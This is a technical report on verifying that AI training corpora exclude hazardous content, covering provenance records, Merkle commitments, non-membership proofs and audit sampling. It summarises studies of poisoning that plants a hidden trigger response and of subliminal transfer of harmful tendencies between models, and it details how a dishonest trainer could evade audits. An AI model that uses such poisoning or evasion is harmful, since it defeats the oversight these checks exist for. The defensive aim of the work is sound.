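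| Segregated | Sources may mix if all of them meet the standard | Every document passed the filter |
| Controlled blending | Other material enters in a known proportion | 5% of this model's data was unfiltered |
| Mass balance | The proportion is right only on average | 5% of the data across all our models was unfiltered |
| Book and claim | Credits trade separately from the goods | We paid for another developer's filtering |

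Only the two strictest models can support an exclusion claim. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, which was closer to controlled blending. Mass balance suits buyers who want to encourage a production method. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a newer part of the standard, explains that nobody in such a system can tell which products came from the certified inputs. A buyer of mass-balance chocolate may support fair-trade farming even if the bar contains no fair-trade cocoa, but someone with a nut allergy couldn't rely on a nut-free label that worked this way.

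BSI (2020), the British standards body, adds that a supply chain that uses several chain-of-custody models can be described only by the weakest of them. One unfiltered dataset from a vendor would therefore turn a segregated corpus into a blended one. ISO also warns that a chain of custody alone cannot support a claim about a product. For example, a trainer could keep filtered and unfiltered text separate even if the filter did not work.

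### Making the numbers add up

Drug manufacturers must account for the use of each lot of an ingredient, and must compare the amount of product they made with the amount that the recipe should yield. The equivalent check for a stage of a data pipeline is:

$$\text{documents received} = \text{documents kept} + \text{documents removed}$$

The number received at each stage should also equal the number kept at the stage before. Here is an invented pipeline that starts with a million documents:

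| Stage | Received | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 960,000 |
| Deduplication | 960,000 | 210,000 | 750,000 |
| Hazard filter | 750,000 | 15,000 | 735,000 |
| Packing into sequences | 741,000 | 0 | 741,000 |

Every row balances, but packing received 6,000 more documents than the filter kept. Perhaps someone loaded a folder of scanned papers straight into the last stage. The same check would reveal a file the filter dropped in a crash or a lot someone loaded twice.

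Factories allow some tolerance because powder sticks to machines and labels tear. Software doesn't lose data this way, so a trainer can and should require a difference of exactly zero. A tolerance of 0.1% would hide all the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

Counts alone miss a swap. If someone puts 500 removed documents back and takes 500 harmless ones out, the totals don't change. The trainer can prevent this by reconciling lists of hashes. With $R$, $K$ and $X$ for the sets of documents received, kept and removed at a filtering stage, the check becomes:

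$$R = K \cup X, \qquad K \cap X = \varnothing$$

Every document received must then appear on exactly one of the other two lists. This check works for filtering, which doesn't change a document's text. Stages that rewrite text also need links between old and new identifiers.

Even the stricter check cannot detect a hazardous document that the filter wrongly kept. The counts also balance if a trusted batch skips the filter, because its documents are recorded as kept, and only their missing scores would reveal the skip. The check also cannot detect data that was never recorded. Suppose the 735,000 documents average 1,000 tokens and each training step uses 500,000 tokens. One pass through the data should then take 1,470 steps, and a much longer run would be suspicious. But the 100,000 tokens that restored a model's predictions in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would fill only a fifth of one step,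 so a dishonest trainer could substitute them for declared text without adding a step.

### Software that records lineage

Software companies face a related problem, because attackers can slip malicious code into a program between the programmer and the user. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed *in-toto* to address this. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement with the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier then checks that the right people signed and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next, much like the reconciliation above.

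SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google proposed in 2021, grades how much a verifier can trust a statement about how a file was built. At the first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, that service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the people who run the builds. A trainer could treat a filtering job as a build and the filtered dataset as its product. However, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input. That may be enough to find which programs contain a faulty component, but a claim that a dataset excludes hazardous content needs a complete list, because any unlisted input could contain that content.

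A signed manifest is simpler. It lists the hash of every file in a dataset or model, and the signature shows who vouched for the list and that the files haven't changed since. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, base model and software in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. The developer fills it in, and a signature on it proves only that the developer vouches for it.

Research systems try to combine these pieces. *Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), collects signed statements from each stage of a machine-learning pipeline, uses trusted hardware to verify which software ran, and records the statements in a log that reveals later tampering. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), describes a manifest that fixes the data sources, preprocessing, licences and a quota for how much a source may contribute in each pass through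 the data. A quota of zero would exclude a source, but the same text could still arrive through another one. The system covers fine-tuning from a public starting model, so the manifest doesn't cover what that model learned earlier.

All these tools make honest mistakes easier to find, and they make a lie more specific because someone has to sign it. However, they cover only the data that passed through the steps they monitored. A verifier needs separate evidence that the training program could not read any other data before concluding that nothing else went in.

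### Ingredients with a history of their own

Some ingredients, most clearly a base model, come with a history that someone other than the developer recorded. The drug rules let a manufacturer rely on a supplier's analysis of an ingredient only if the manufacturer runs at least one identity test on the ingredient and periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. A developer can easily test the identity of downloaded weights by comparing their hash with the published one. Checking the supplier's analysis would require examining the corpus used to train the model, which the supplier rarely shares. Without that corpus, the developer can truthfully claim at most that it added nothing hazardous itself. The same limit applies to a developer who merges several models, or who enlarges an old one and continues training it.

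Text from another model needs its own entry. The entry should record which model wrote the text, the prompts, and what that model's developer excluded, if anything. The trainer can run the hazard filter over synthetic text, but the filter may miss hazardous content that the other model has reworded.

There is also evidence that harmless-looking text can carry traits of the model that wrote it, which no reader would find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies passed on some of those tendencies, even after the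 researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. The paper also proves that if the two begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. In a smaller experiment, a simple image model learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's responses to random noise, again only when the two shared initial weights. This suggests that skills can be transferred this way as well as preferences. However, the experiments did not test hazardous knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, which contains far more information than a preference for owls.

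This route is probably a minor concern for a trainer who starts from fresh random weights and buys text from an unrelated model. It matters more for a company that trains a filtered and an unfiltered model from a common checkpoint and then uses one to write data for the other. A verifier can tell these cases apart only if the record gives the ancestry of both models.

The record has to cover later training stages as thoroughly as pretraining, up to the exact weights that the developer releases, because a short final run can undo much of the filtering. Some later stages don't use a fixed set of documents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the trainer adjusts it according to a score, which often comes from another model. If the tasks involve searching the web, the model may read pages during training that no filter has checked. The record would have to include the tasks,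 the scoring model and everything the search tool returned.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reconciliation works in a factory because the same material can't be in two places at once. If the record shows that a kilogram of an ingredient was incinerated and the weights match, that kilogram didn't go into the tablets. Data is easily copied, so a document can be listed as removed but stay in the trainer's storage and enter the training run. Quarantine does little for data unless the trainer also controls which people and programs can open the files.

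Dilution is also less reassuring in training data than in food. A limit of 20 parts per million makes sense for gluten because most people with coeliac disease can tolerate very small amounts. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the same limit would allow 10 million tokens, which is 100 times what Glarou and Jaggi needed for their result and about a thirtieth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack. Both experiments concentrated the material at the end of training, and a model might learn less from the same text scattered through pretraining.

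Research on poisoned data, which attackers plant to corrupt a model, gives some reason not to count on a large corpus to drown out a few documents. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models a hidden response to a trigger, whether the models had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The larger models' additional training data did not dilute the effect. Learning to react to a trigger is much simpler than learning a protocol, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to hazardous knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a model's response to a few documents need not shrink in proportion to their share of the corpus.

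Food firms trace lots largely so that they can recall bad ones, but a trainer who finds a bad lot of data can't cleanly remove its influence from the weights, let alone from copies that people have downloaded. Good records offer a partial remedy if they show when the lot first entered training. The trainer can then go back to the last checkpoint before that point and continue without the lot, which may save most of the compute needed to start again.

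Digital records are also easier to forge than paper ones. Forging a year of paper batch records, with dozens of signatures and matching deliveries, would require many people to conspire. A trainer who controls all the signing keys could use a script to generate a complete false record whose totals all balance, even after the model was finished, unless it had already published something that fixed the true record, such as a Merkle root (a single hash computed from the hashes of all the entries).

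## Sealing the record with cryptographic commitments

A Merkle root is only 32 bytes long, however large the corpus. A trainer who publishes one can later prove that a given document is in the record without revealing the rest, and can't alter an entry without changing the root.

### Building the tree

The trainer first hashes every document, usually with SHA-256, a standard function that gives a 32-byte result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding any two files with the same hash would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

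SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so imagine a toy hash function that turns each document into a two-digit number. A corpus of four documents has the hashes 12, 47, 63 and 85. To combine two hashes $x$ and $y$, the trainer computes $3x + 7y$ and keeps the last two digits. The trainer combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results, until one number is left:

```
            83
         /      \
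      65          84
     /  \        /  \
   12    47    63    85
```

The 65, for example, comes from 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365. The number at the top, 83, is the root. If someone edits the third document and its hash changes from 63 to 20, the 84 above it becomes 55 and the root becomes 80, which doesn't match the published 83.

To prove that the third document is in the corpus, the trainer gives the verifier that document and the numbers 85 and 65. The verifier hashes the document to get 63, combines 63 with 85 to get 84, and combines 65 with 84 to get 83. The other three documents stay hidden.

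In a real tree, each parent is the SHA-256 hash of its two children joined end to end. When a level has an odd number of hashes, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs the last one with a copy of itself. Under that rule, a corpus of three documents has the same root as one in which the third document appears twice, so the trainer should publish the number of documents along with the root.

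Each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. A tree with 29 levels can hold about 537 million, so a membership proof for one document among 400 million takes 29 hashes of 32 bytes, or 928 bytes. A corpus twice as large would need one more hash. As *Compact Merkle Multiproofs* (2020) explains, proofs for several documents overlap, so a joint proof can be shorter. In the toy tree, separate proofs for 47 and 63 take four numbers, but a joint proof needs only 12 and 85, because the verifier can work out 65 and 84.

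Hashing takes very little computation compared with training. At roughly four bytes per token, a corpus of 500 billion tokens is about 2 terabytes of text. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second, a reasonable figure for current hardware, would finish in a little over half an hour. A 32-core machine could hash 15 trillion tokens in about the same time, though reading that much text from storage would probably take longer. The hashes of 400 million documents take up 12.8 gigabytes, and the whole tree about twice that.

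The root should commit to each example's provenance record as well as its text. Akgül and colleagues hash each training example together with its source, its licence and a hash that identifies the preprocessing. For an exclusion claim, the trainer should add the filter's version and score, so that it couldn't invent scores after committing to the root for a batch that had skipped the filter.

### Proving that a document is absent

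The hashes in the toy tree run in ascending order, so the trainer can also prove that a document is not in the tree (a non-membership proof). Suppose the verifier asks about a document whose hash is 50. The trainer proves that 47 is the second leaf (an entry in the bottom row) and that 63 is the third. The verifier works out each leaf's position from whether the hashes in its proof are joined on the left or the right. Since 50 would have to be between these two leaves, and they are adjacent, it is not in the tree.

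This works only if all the leaves are in order. If the trainer arranged them as 12, 47, 63, 50, the same kind of proof would appear to show that 50 is absent, although it is the fourth leaf. Someone therefore has to check the order, which is quick for an auditor who can see all the leaves. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which deals with databases held by an untrusted cloud company, calls the required property completeness, meaning that the company must not be able to return an empty answer when a matching record exists.

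A sparse Merkle tree gives every possible hash its own place, so the trainer proves a document is absent by showing that its place is empty. For SHA-256, the tree has 2^256 leaves. *V'CER* (2022), which uses these trees to check device certificates on networks with limited capacity, notes that there are too many leaves to compute, but most can stay unassigned. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the trainer computes only the branches that lead to a document. A full proof would contain 256 hashes, but *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) points out that the trainer can omit those of empty branches. With 400 million documents, about 29 hashes remain.

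A trainer could still cheat by putting a document's hash in the wrong place, which would make the document seem absent. The trainer could then never prove that the document was present, so a verifier who demanded a membership proof for every document in a sample of training batches would catch the cheating if the sample included that document.

### One changed character

Both kinds of tree prove only that an exact string of bytes is absent. If a trainer adds a space to a hazardous paper, its hash changes, and the non-membership proof for the original remains valid. This can also happen by accident, because two programs may extract text from the same PDF with different line breaks. A verifier who hashes their own copy could then receive a valid proof of absence for a paper that is in the corpus.

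Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues encountered this problem in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) when designing proofs that a company had removed a person's data from a model. The company could delete a record, prove its absence, and add the same data again under a new identifier. A public log of additions could in principle expose this, but the new entry might instead have come from an honest user with similar data, and the researchers left the problem unsolved.

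To remove accidental differences in formatting, the trainer normalises every document before hashing, for example by converting it to lower case, using single spaces and removing punctuation. The trainer has to publish these rules with the root so that verifiers can apply them to their own copies. Even after normalisation, a single changed word prevents a match. Formatting matters less for genomes, but a single mutation has the same effect.

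Matching short passages catches more. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, hash each batch of training data in two ways. A secure hash fixes the whole batch, and a rolling hash gives a value for every run, or window, of $L$ consecutive tokens. The program treats each token as a number, and the value for the window that starts at token $d_r$ is:

$$H_r = d_r a^{L-1} + d_{r+1} a^{L-2} + \dots + d_{r+L-1} \pmod p$$

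Here $a$ is a fixed number, $p$ is a large prime, and "mod $p$" means the remainder after dividing by $p$. With $a = 10$, $p = 97$ and windows of three tokens, the tokens 4, 1, 7, 2 give 417 mod 97 = 29 and then 172 mod 97 = 75. The program can get the second value from the first by dropping the 4, multiplying by 10 and adding the 2, so long windows take no more work than short ones.

Liu and Sharma's sample code uses windows of 32 tokens. A document of 1,000 tokens has 969 such windows, and changing one token alters at most 32 of them, so a cheat has to change at least 31 well-spaced tokens to alter them all. A thorough paraphrase or a translation would do that, so a verifier has to search the text itself to find those. Shorter windows match more edited copies, but also more stock phrases, such as copyright notices. The values also take up a lot of space, because there is nearly one per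 token. At eight bytes each, 500 billion values would fill 4 terabytes, twice as much as the text.

### Fixing the date

The trainer has to publish the root before training to show that the record wasn't invented afterwards. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, the model's owner publishes the roots of the dataset and the initial model, along with the training rules, before training starts. Anyone with the data can then work out which documents belong in each batch. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes defences against tampering with an audio dataset, says the trainer should also check the root before loading any data, and stop if it doesn't match.

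The verifier also needs evidence of when the trainer published the root. A timestamping service can add the date to the root and sign both, without seeing the corpus. The verifier has to trust the service not to backdate the root.

A public append-only log requires less trust in any one organisation. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy would notice. Websites already rely on a log of this kind, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates used to verify their identities. Tang and colleagues explain that this lets people spot certificates issued by mistake. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing dataset roots in such a log or on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy.

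Even with a reliable date on each root, a trainer could publish roots for many different corpora and later reveal whichever is convenient. Each log entry should therefore name a training run, and the verifier should accept only one initial root per run. Liu and Sharma apply a similar rule to training attempts. Their verifier registers one attempt per single-use number and rejects any run the trainer abandons, so a trainer can't keep restarting until the random checks happen to miss the cheating.

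A timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain date, but training might have begun earlier. To rule this out, the trainer can use the root to generate the model's random initial weights, since a run that starts from those weights can't have begun before the root existed. Because trainers also change their data mix during a run, they would have to publish a new root before each new lot of data enters training, and continue this through every later stage until release.

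### Keeping the corpus private

The root reveals practically nothing about the corpus, but the proofs can reveal some of its contents. In the simple tree above, a membership proof includes the hash of a neighbouring document. Anyone who has that hash can check whether it came from a particular public web page by hashing the page and comparing the hashes. A competitor who obtained the full list of hashes could use its own web crawl to identify many of the trainer's sources.

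Rolling hashes reveal even more. Each value is determined by the previous value, the token that leaves the window, and the token that enters it. If $p$ is large, anyone who has $a$, $p$ and the values in order can recover much of the text by trying pairs of tokens.

To prevent guessing, the trainer adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains, for transport data, that a membership proof with salts reveals nothing about the other items. However, outsiders can no longer compute a document's hash, so they can't look it up. Non-membership proofs also become unreliable, because an absent document has no salt and the trainer could invent one that leads to an empty place.

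*CoSMeTIC*, by Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues (2026), lets patients check whether a clinical study used their data. Salts cause less trouble there because each patient holds the salt for their own record. Nobody holds a salt in the same way for a hazardous paper on the web. A trainer could instead use one secret key for the whole corpus and publish a commitment to the key before training. Every document would then have one definite place in the tree, and an auditor with the key could look up any document, but the public could not.

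A published list of removed documents would be dangerous even if hashed. Someone with a large web crawl could hash every page and keep those that match. In the invented corpus from the section on filters, this would raise the share of hazardous documents from one in 40,000 to about one in 405. Publishing plain hashes of only the kept documents isn't much safer, because the same person could find most of the removed pages by discarding every page that matches. Unlimited public queries would have the same effect. The trainer can safely publish the root, but queries should probably go through a vetted auditor.

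### How long the seal lasts

People may run copies of an open-weight model for decades, so the evidence for an exclusion claim has to last as long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards body NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

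Outside experts have tried to infer what is affected from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. The advisory tells operators of sensitive government systems to check for several methods, including 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures and key exchange. It still allows a larger curve and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that AI has made no progress against RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve, so the advisory might have allowed them anyway.

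The NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, includes methods for signatures and key exchange but no hash functions. The signatures on a provenance record are therefore probably at greater risk than its Merkle root, though outsiders can't be certain while the affected algorithms remain secret.

If a signature method is broken by 2040, someone could then forge a signature dated 2026. A dishonest trainer already has its own key, so it would want to forge the timestamping service's signature. It could then backdate the root of a corpus assembled years after training. Genuine signatures from 2026 would also stop being useful as evidence, because a verifier couldn't tell them from forgeries. Liu and Sharma sign each entry in their record with a new single-use key. This limits the damage from a stolen key but doesn't help if the signature method is broken.

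The trainer can renew an old signature before its method fails by getting a new timestamp, signed with a stronger method, that covers both the record and the old signature. Nobody knows how much time is left to do this. US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda suggests this could mean the attack works but is still too expensive for most organisations.

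The post-quantum replacements may not stay secure for decades either. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards, and Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, describe how organisations should move to them. But in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be ready to change algorithms rather than rely on one. For a provenance record, that could mean signing with two unrelated methods, so that a forger has to break both. Independent copies of a public log also help, because they show what an entry contained in 2026 whether or not its signature is still secure.

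Merkle roots should stay secure longer than signatures. If somebody learned in 2040 how to create pairs of files with the same SHA-256 hash, a trainer still couldn't use that method to replace a file in a 2026 corpus without changing its root, because one file of the pair would have to be in the corpus already. The trainer would need to find a match for an existing file, which is harder. Researchers first created matching pairs for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, and two decades later nobody had published a practical way to match an existing file.

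A trainer who already knew of a weakness in 2026 could have planted one file of a matching pair. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models, so a verifier may be relying on cryptography to check the same companies that discover its flaws first. Both say they promptly told the US government about these weaknesses, but that might not reassure a rival government acting as the verifier.

### An unchanged record can still be false

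A root with a reliable date proves that the record hasn't changed since that date, but not that the record was true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which protects records from tampering but doesn't prove that training was done correctly. A trainer can commit to a log that gives harmless scores to documents the filter never examined. The commitment still makes such a lie riskier, because an auditor who gains access to the corpus years later can rerun the filter, and the trainer can't swap in a cleaner corpus beforehand.

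The root also doesn't prove that the trainer used the corpus. A trainer could publish the root of a filtered corpus and then train on a different one, and every membership and non-membership proof would still be valid. To detect this, a verifier has to link the root to the model's weights, for example by rerunning part of the training.

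## Searching a sealed corpus for hazardous content

Suppose for now that the trainer did use the corpus behind the published root. The verifier still has to find out whether hazardous documents remain in it, and the trainer wants to reveal as little of it as possible. A verifier can use any of four methods, or combine them:

| Method | What the verifier sees | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to trust |
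|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan on a secure cluster | Every document, or the auditor's report | How many documents a test flags, and what they contain | The test, and the auditor who runs it |
| Queries for known documents | A yes or no for each, with a proof | Whether those texts are present | The rules for matching texts, and the order of the tree |
| Random sampling | The sampled documents | An upper limit on the hazardous share | The random choice, and whoever judges the samples |
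| Classifier inside a proof or an attested chip | Only the result | Whether the flagged share is below a limit | The classifier, and the cryptography or the chip's maker |

### Scanning every document

For a full scan, the auditor brings a classifier to a secure cluster, a group of computers that holds a copy of the corpus and has no outside connection. The auditor recomputes the Merkle root to confirm that the copy matches the files the trainer committed to. The classifier then scores every document, the auditor reads those with the highest scores, and only a short report leaves the building.

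The search needs little compute compared with training, since the *Deep Ignorance* filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The auditor's reading time is a tighter limit, because at a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 4 million harmless documents in the earlier example, far more than the auditor could read.

The auditor can rerun the trainer's own filter to confirm that it ran on every document, but not to learn what it misses. The filter will flag nothing in the filtered corpus whether its recall is 50% or 99%, because the trainer has already removed everything it flags. To find what it missed, the auditor needs a different test, such as a larger classifier or one trained on other examples. If the filter missed 100 hazardous documents and the second test had 80% recall, the second test would find about 80 of them, provided that the two tests made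 unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might miss hazardous content that has been paraphrased well.

A third-party auditor sees everything, so the trainer has to trust the auditor with its secrets, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's report. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that such auditors are rarely practical, because they would need strong security and a deep understanding of how companies train models, and often no candidate is trusted by both sides. This argument applies best to voluntary audits. A regulator that can demand access doesn't need the trainer to agree to the auditor, although it still needs the expertise and the security.

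### Looking for known documents

An auditor with a list of dangerous documents can use non-membership proofs to check that the corpus contains no exact copies of them, without seeing any other text. To find quotations and partial copies, the auditor needs a searchable index of the text itself. Researchers have built such indexes for several open corpora, and a cooperative trainer could offer a similar one.

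*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a public search engine for the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The tool finds exact phrases and passages that share many words with the query. It shows at most 128 words of a document at a time, which makes reconstructing the corpus impractical, and it blanks out personal information that it recognises. A trainer could give an auditor the same kind of limited view. However, even 128 words of a dangerous protocol may be too much to show the public.

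Piktus and colleagues also found that BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears at least 47 times in the corpus, but not a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, which appears at least seven times. Finding a hazardous document in the corpus therefore disproves the claim that such content was excluded, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the document.

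*Infini-gram* (2024) extended exact search to a trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends the infini-gram engine to find training documents that contain the same phrases as a model's answer. It searches the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The system covers 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. An auditor could question the model about a hazardous subject and then look up training documents that share the answer's wording. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document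 did not necessarily cause the answer, and that their tool makes problematic content in the corpus easier to find.

Indexing a commercial corpus would also be practical. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text, roughly 11 trillion tokens, in 50 days on one machine, and calculates that 75 such machines would need 19 hours. The index is less than half the size of the text. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character phrase took up to 25 seconds, and anyone can submit queries through a website.

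All these exact searches miss altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match and leaves only short fragments that many documents share.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a more tolerant search. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and accepts near matches and a few added or missing words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. The researchers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into training text. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the tolerant search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real leaks. Exact matching therefore missed at least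 7.9% of the leaks the two methods found, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

Even the tolerant search compares words one to one, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would also miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation. Genomes are easier to search, because biologists have long had tools that find similar sequences. For prose, a trainer can prove at most that the corpus contains no close copy of any document on a given list, and the list will never include every dangerous document.

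### Drawing random samples

Sampling doesn't need a list. The auditor picks random positions in the committed corpus, and the trainer supplies the documents at those positions with membership proofs. The auditor must pick after the trainer has published the root, or the trainer could put harmless documents in the chosen positions. The trainer must also produce every document the auditor picks, or it could hide hazardous documents by claiming to have lost them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) sets this rule for its own protocol, in which the verifier rejects the run instead of drawing again if the trainer can't open a sampled item.

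If a fraction $f$ of the corpus is hazardous, the chance that $k$ random samples all miss it is:

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^k$$

Take the filtered corpus from the earlier example, with 100 hazardous documents left among about 400 million. Here $f$ is one in 4 million. For a 95% chance of drawing even one hazardous document, the auditor has to bring the chance of a miss down to 0.05:

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f} = 12{,}000{,}000$$

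At one minute per document, 100 people would need about a year to read 12 million documents. An auditor with a classifier and access to the corpus might as well scan all of it. Sampling is useful mainly when each check takes a lot of time or computation, such as when an expert reads the document or the trainer has to produce a cryptographic proof.

The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude from a sample with no hazardous documents in it:

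| Clean documents sampled | Hazardous share, with 95% confidence | Most that could remain among 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 4 million |
| 15,000 | Below 0.02% | 80,000 |
| 1 million | Below 0.0003% | 1,200 |
| 12 million | Below 0.000025% | 100 |

A few thousand samples can support a claim that hazardous content makes up a small share of the corpus, but a claim of near-total absence needs a full scan. If the corpus contained only one hazardous document, the auditor would have to sample 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding it.

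How much this matters depends on how much hazardous text makes a model dangerous. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models was about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. If a trainer had left that much in the declared corpus, an auditor would need only about 5,400 samples to have a 95% chance of finding some of it. For the much smaller amount in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number is about 600,000. (Both figures assume that the auditor samples in proportion to length and recognises the material on sight.)

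The auditor can use the provenance record to sample where hazardous documents are more likely to be. If the record labels 4 million documents as biology, and all 100 hazardous documents are among them, 120,000 random samples from that group give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Documents that scored just below the filter's cut-off are also worth sampling. Because a dishonest trainer could mislabel a dangerous paper as cookery, the auditor should also draw some samples from the whole corpus.

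### Estimating a flagged fraction

An auditor often can't expect a sample with no flagged documents, because any classifier flags some harmless ones. The auditor then has to estimate the flagged fraction and compare it with an agreed limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a claim about this fraction, called a data-content attestation. Before training, the trainer commits to keeping the fraction of data that a public classifier flags below a threshold. It later proves what the classifier's results were for a random sample of the committed documents.

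To get from the sample to the whole corpus, they suggest the Hoeffding bound, a standard result in statistics. It says that the chance of a sample understating the true fraction by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. For 95% confidence, the number of samples is:

$$k = \frac{\ln 20}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A precision of one percentage point requires 14,979 samples, which is practical. But to distinguish 100 hazardous documents among 400 million from none, $\varepsilon$ has to be one in 4 million, and the formula gives about $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ samples, or 60,000 times the number of documents in the corpus.

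The number is so large because the Hoeffding bound is poorly suited to rare events. It has to hold for every possible fraction, including 50%, where random samples vary the most. When almost nothing is hazardous, samples vary much less, and the simpler formula above gives only 12 million. Halving $\varepsilon$ also quadruples the Hoeffding number, while halving $f$ only doubles the simpler formula's result. An attestation about rare content could use an exact binomial calculation instead, though it would still need millions of samples.

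Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect attestations against "semantic smuggling" within the committed data to need denser sampling than attestations about how much computing was used. A trainer who secretly uses a larger model or more data leaves several kinds of evidence, such as extra traffic between machines, but swapping harmless documents for hazardous ones of the same length leaves none of this evidence.

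### Proving what a classifier found

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit, with which a trainer can answer questions about a hidden dataset without showing it to an auditor. It has two stages:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the training examples and to the final weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on those examples produced those weights.
2. The verifier sends a function to compute on the data, the weights or both, such as "count the documents that this classifier flags". The trainer runs it and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data.

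Anyone can check the proofs later, and each check takes about ten milliseconds. The verifier learns the answer and the model's architecture, which ZkAudit does not hide, but nothing else about the data or the weights. The function can in principle be anything a computer can calculate, but the trainer and verifier have to agree on it, because otherwise the verifier could request the documents one by one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a trainer might refuse an audit that revealed its data.

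They tested the system on small models. The largest was a version of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, and the image datasets had between 1,020 and 15,557 training pictures. Proving one training step on one picture took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The second-stage audits cost much less than one might expect from that:

| Question | Data checked | Cost |
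|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender rank an item unfairly low? (within 5 percentage points) | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 percentage point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Does any training picture resemble a copyright holder's picture? | About 1,000 pictures | $108 |

The first two audits relied on the Hoeffding bound, and their actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points, well inside the limits. The copyright audit is the closest to a search for hazardous content. It checks every picture and compares features that a model extracts, so it can catch altered copies that a hash would miss.

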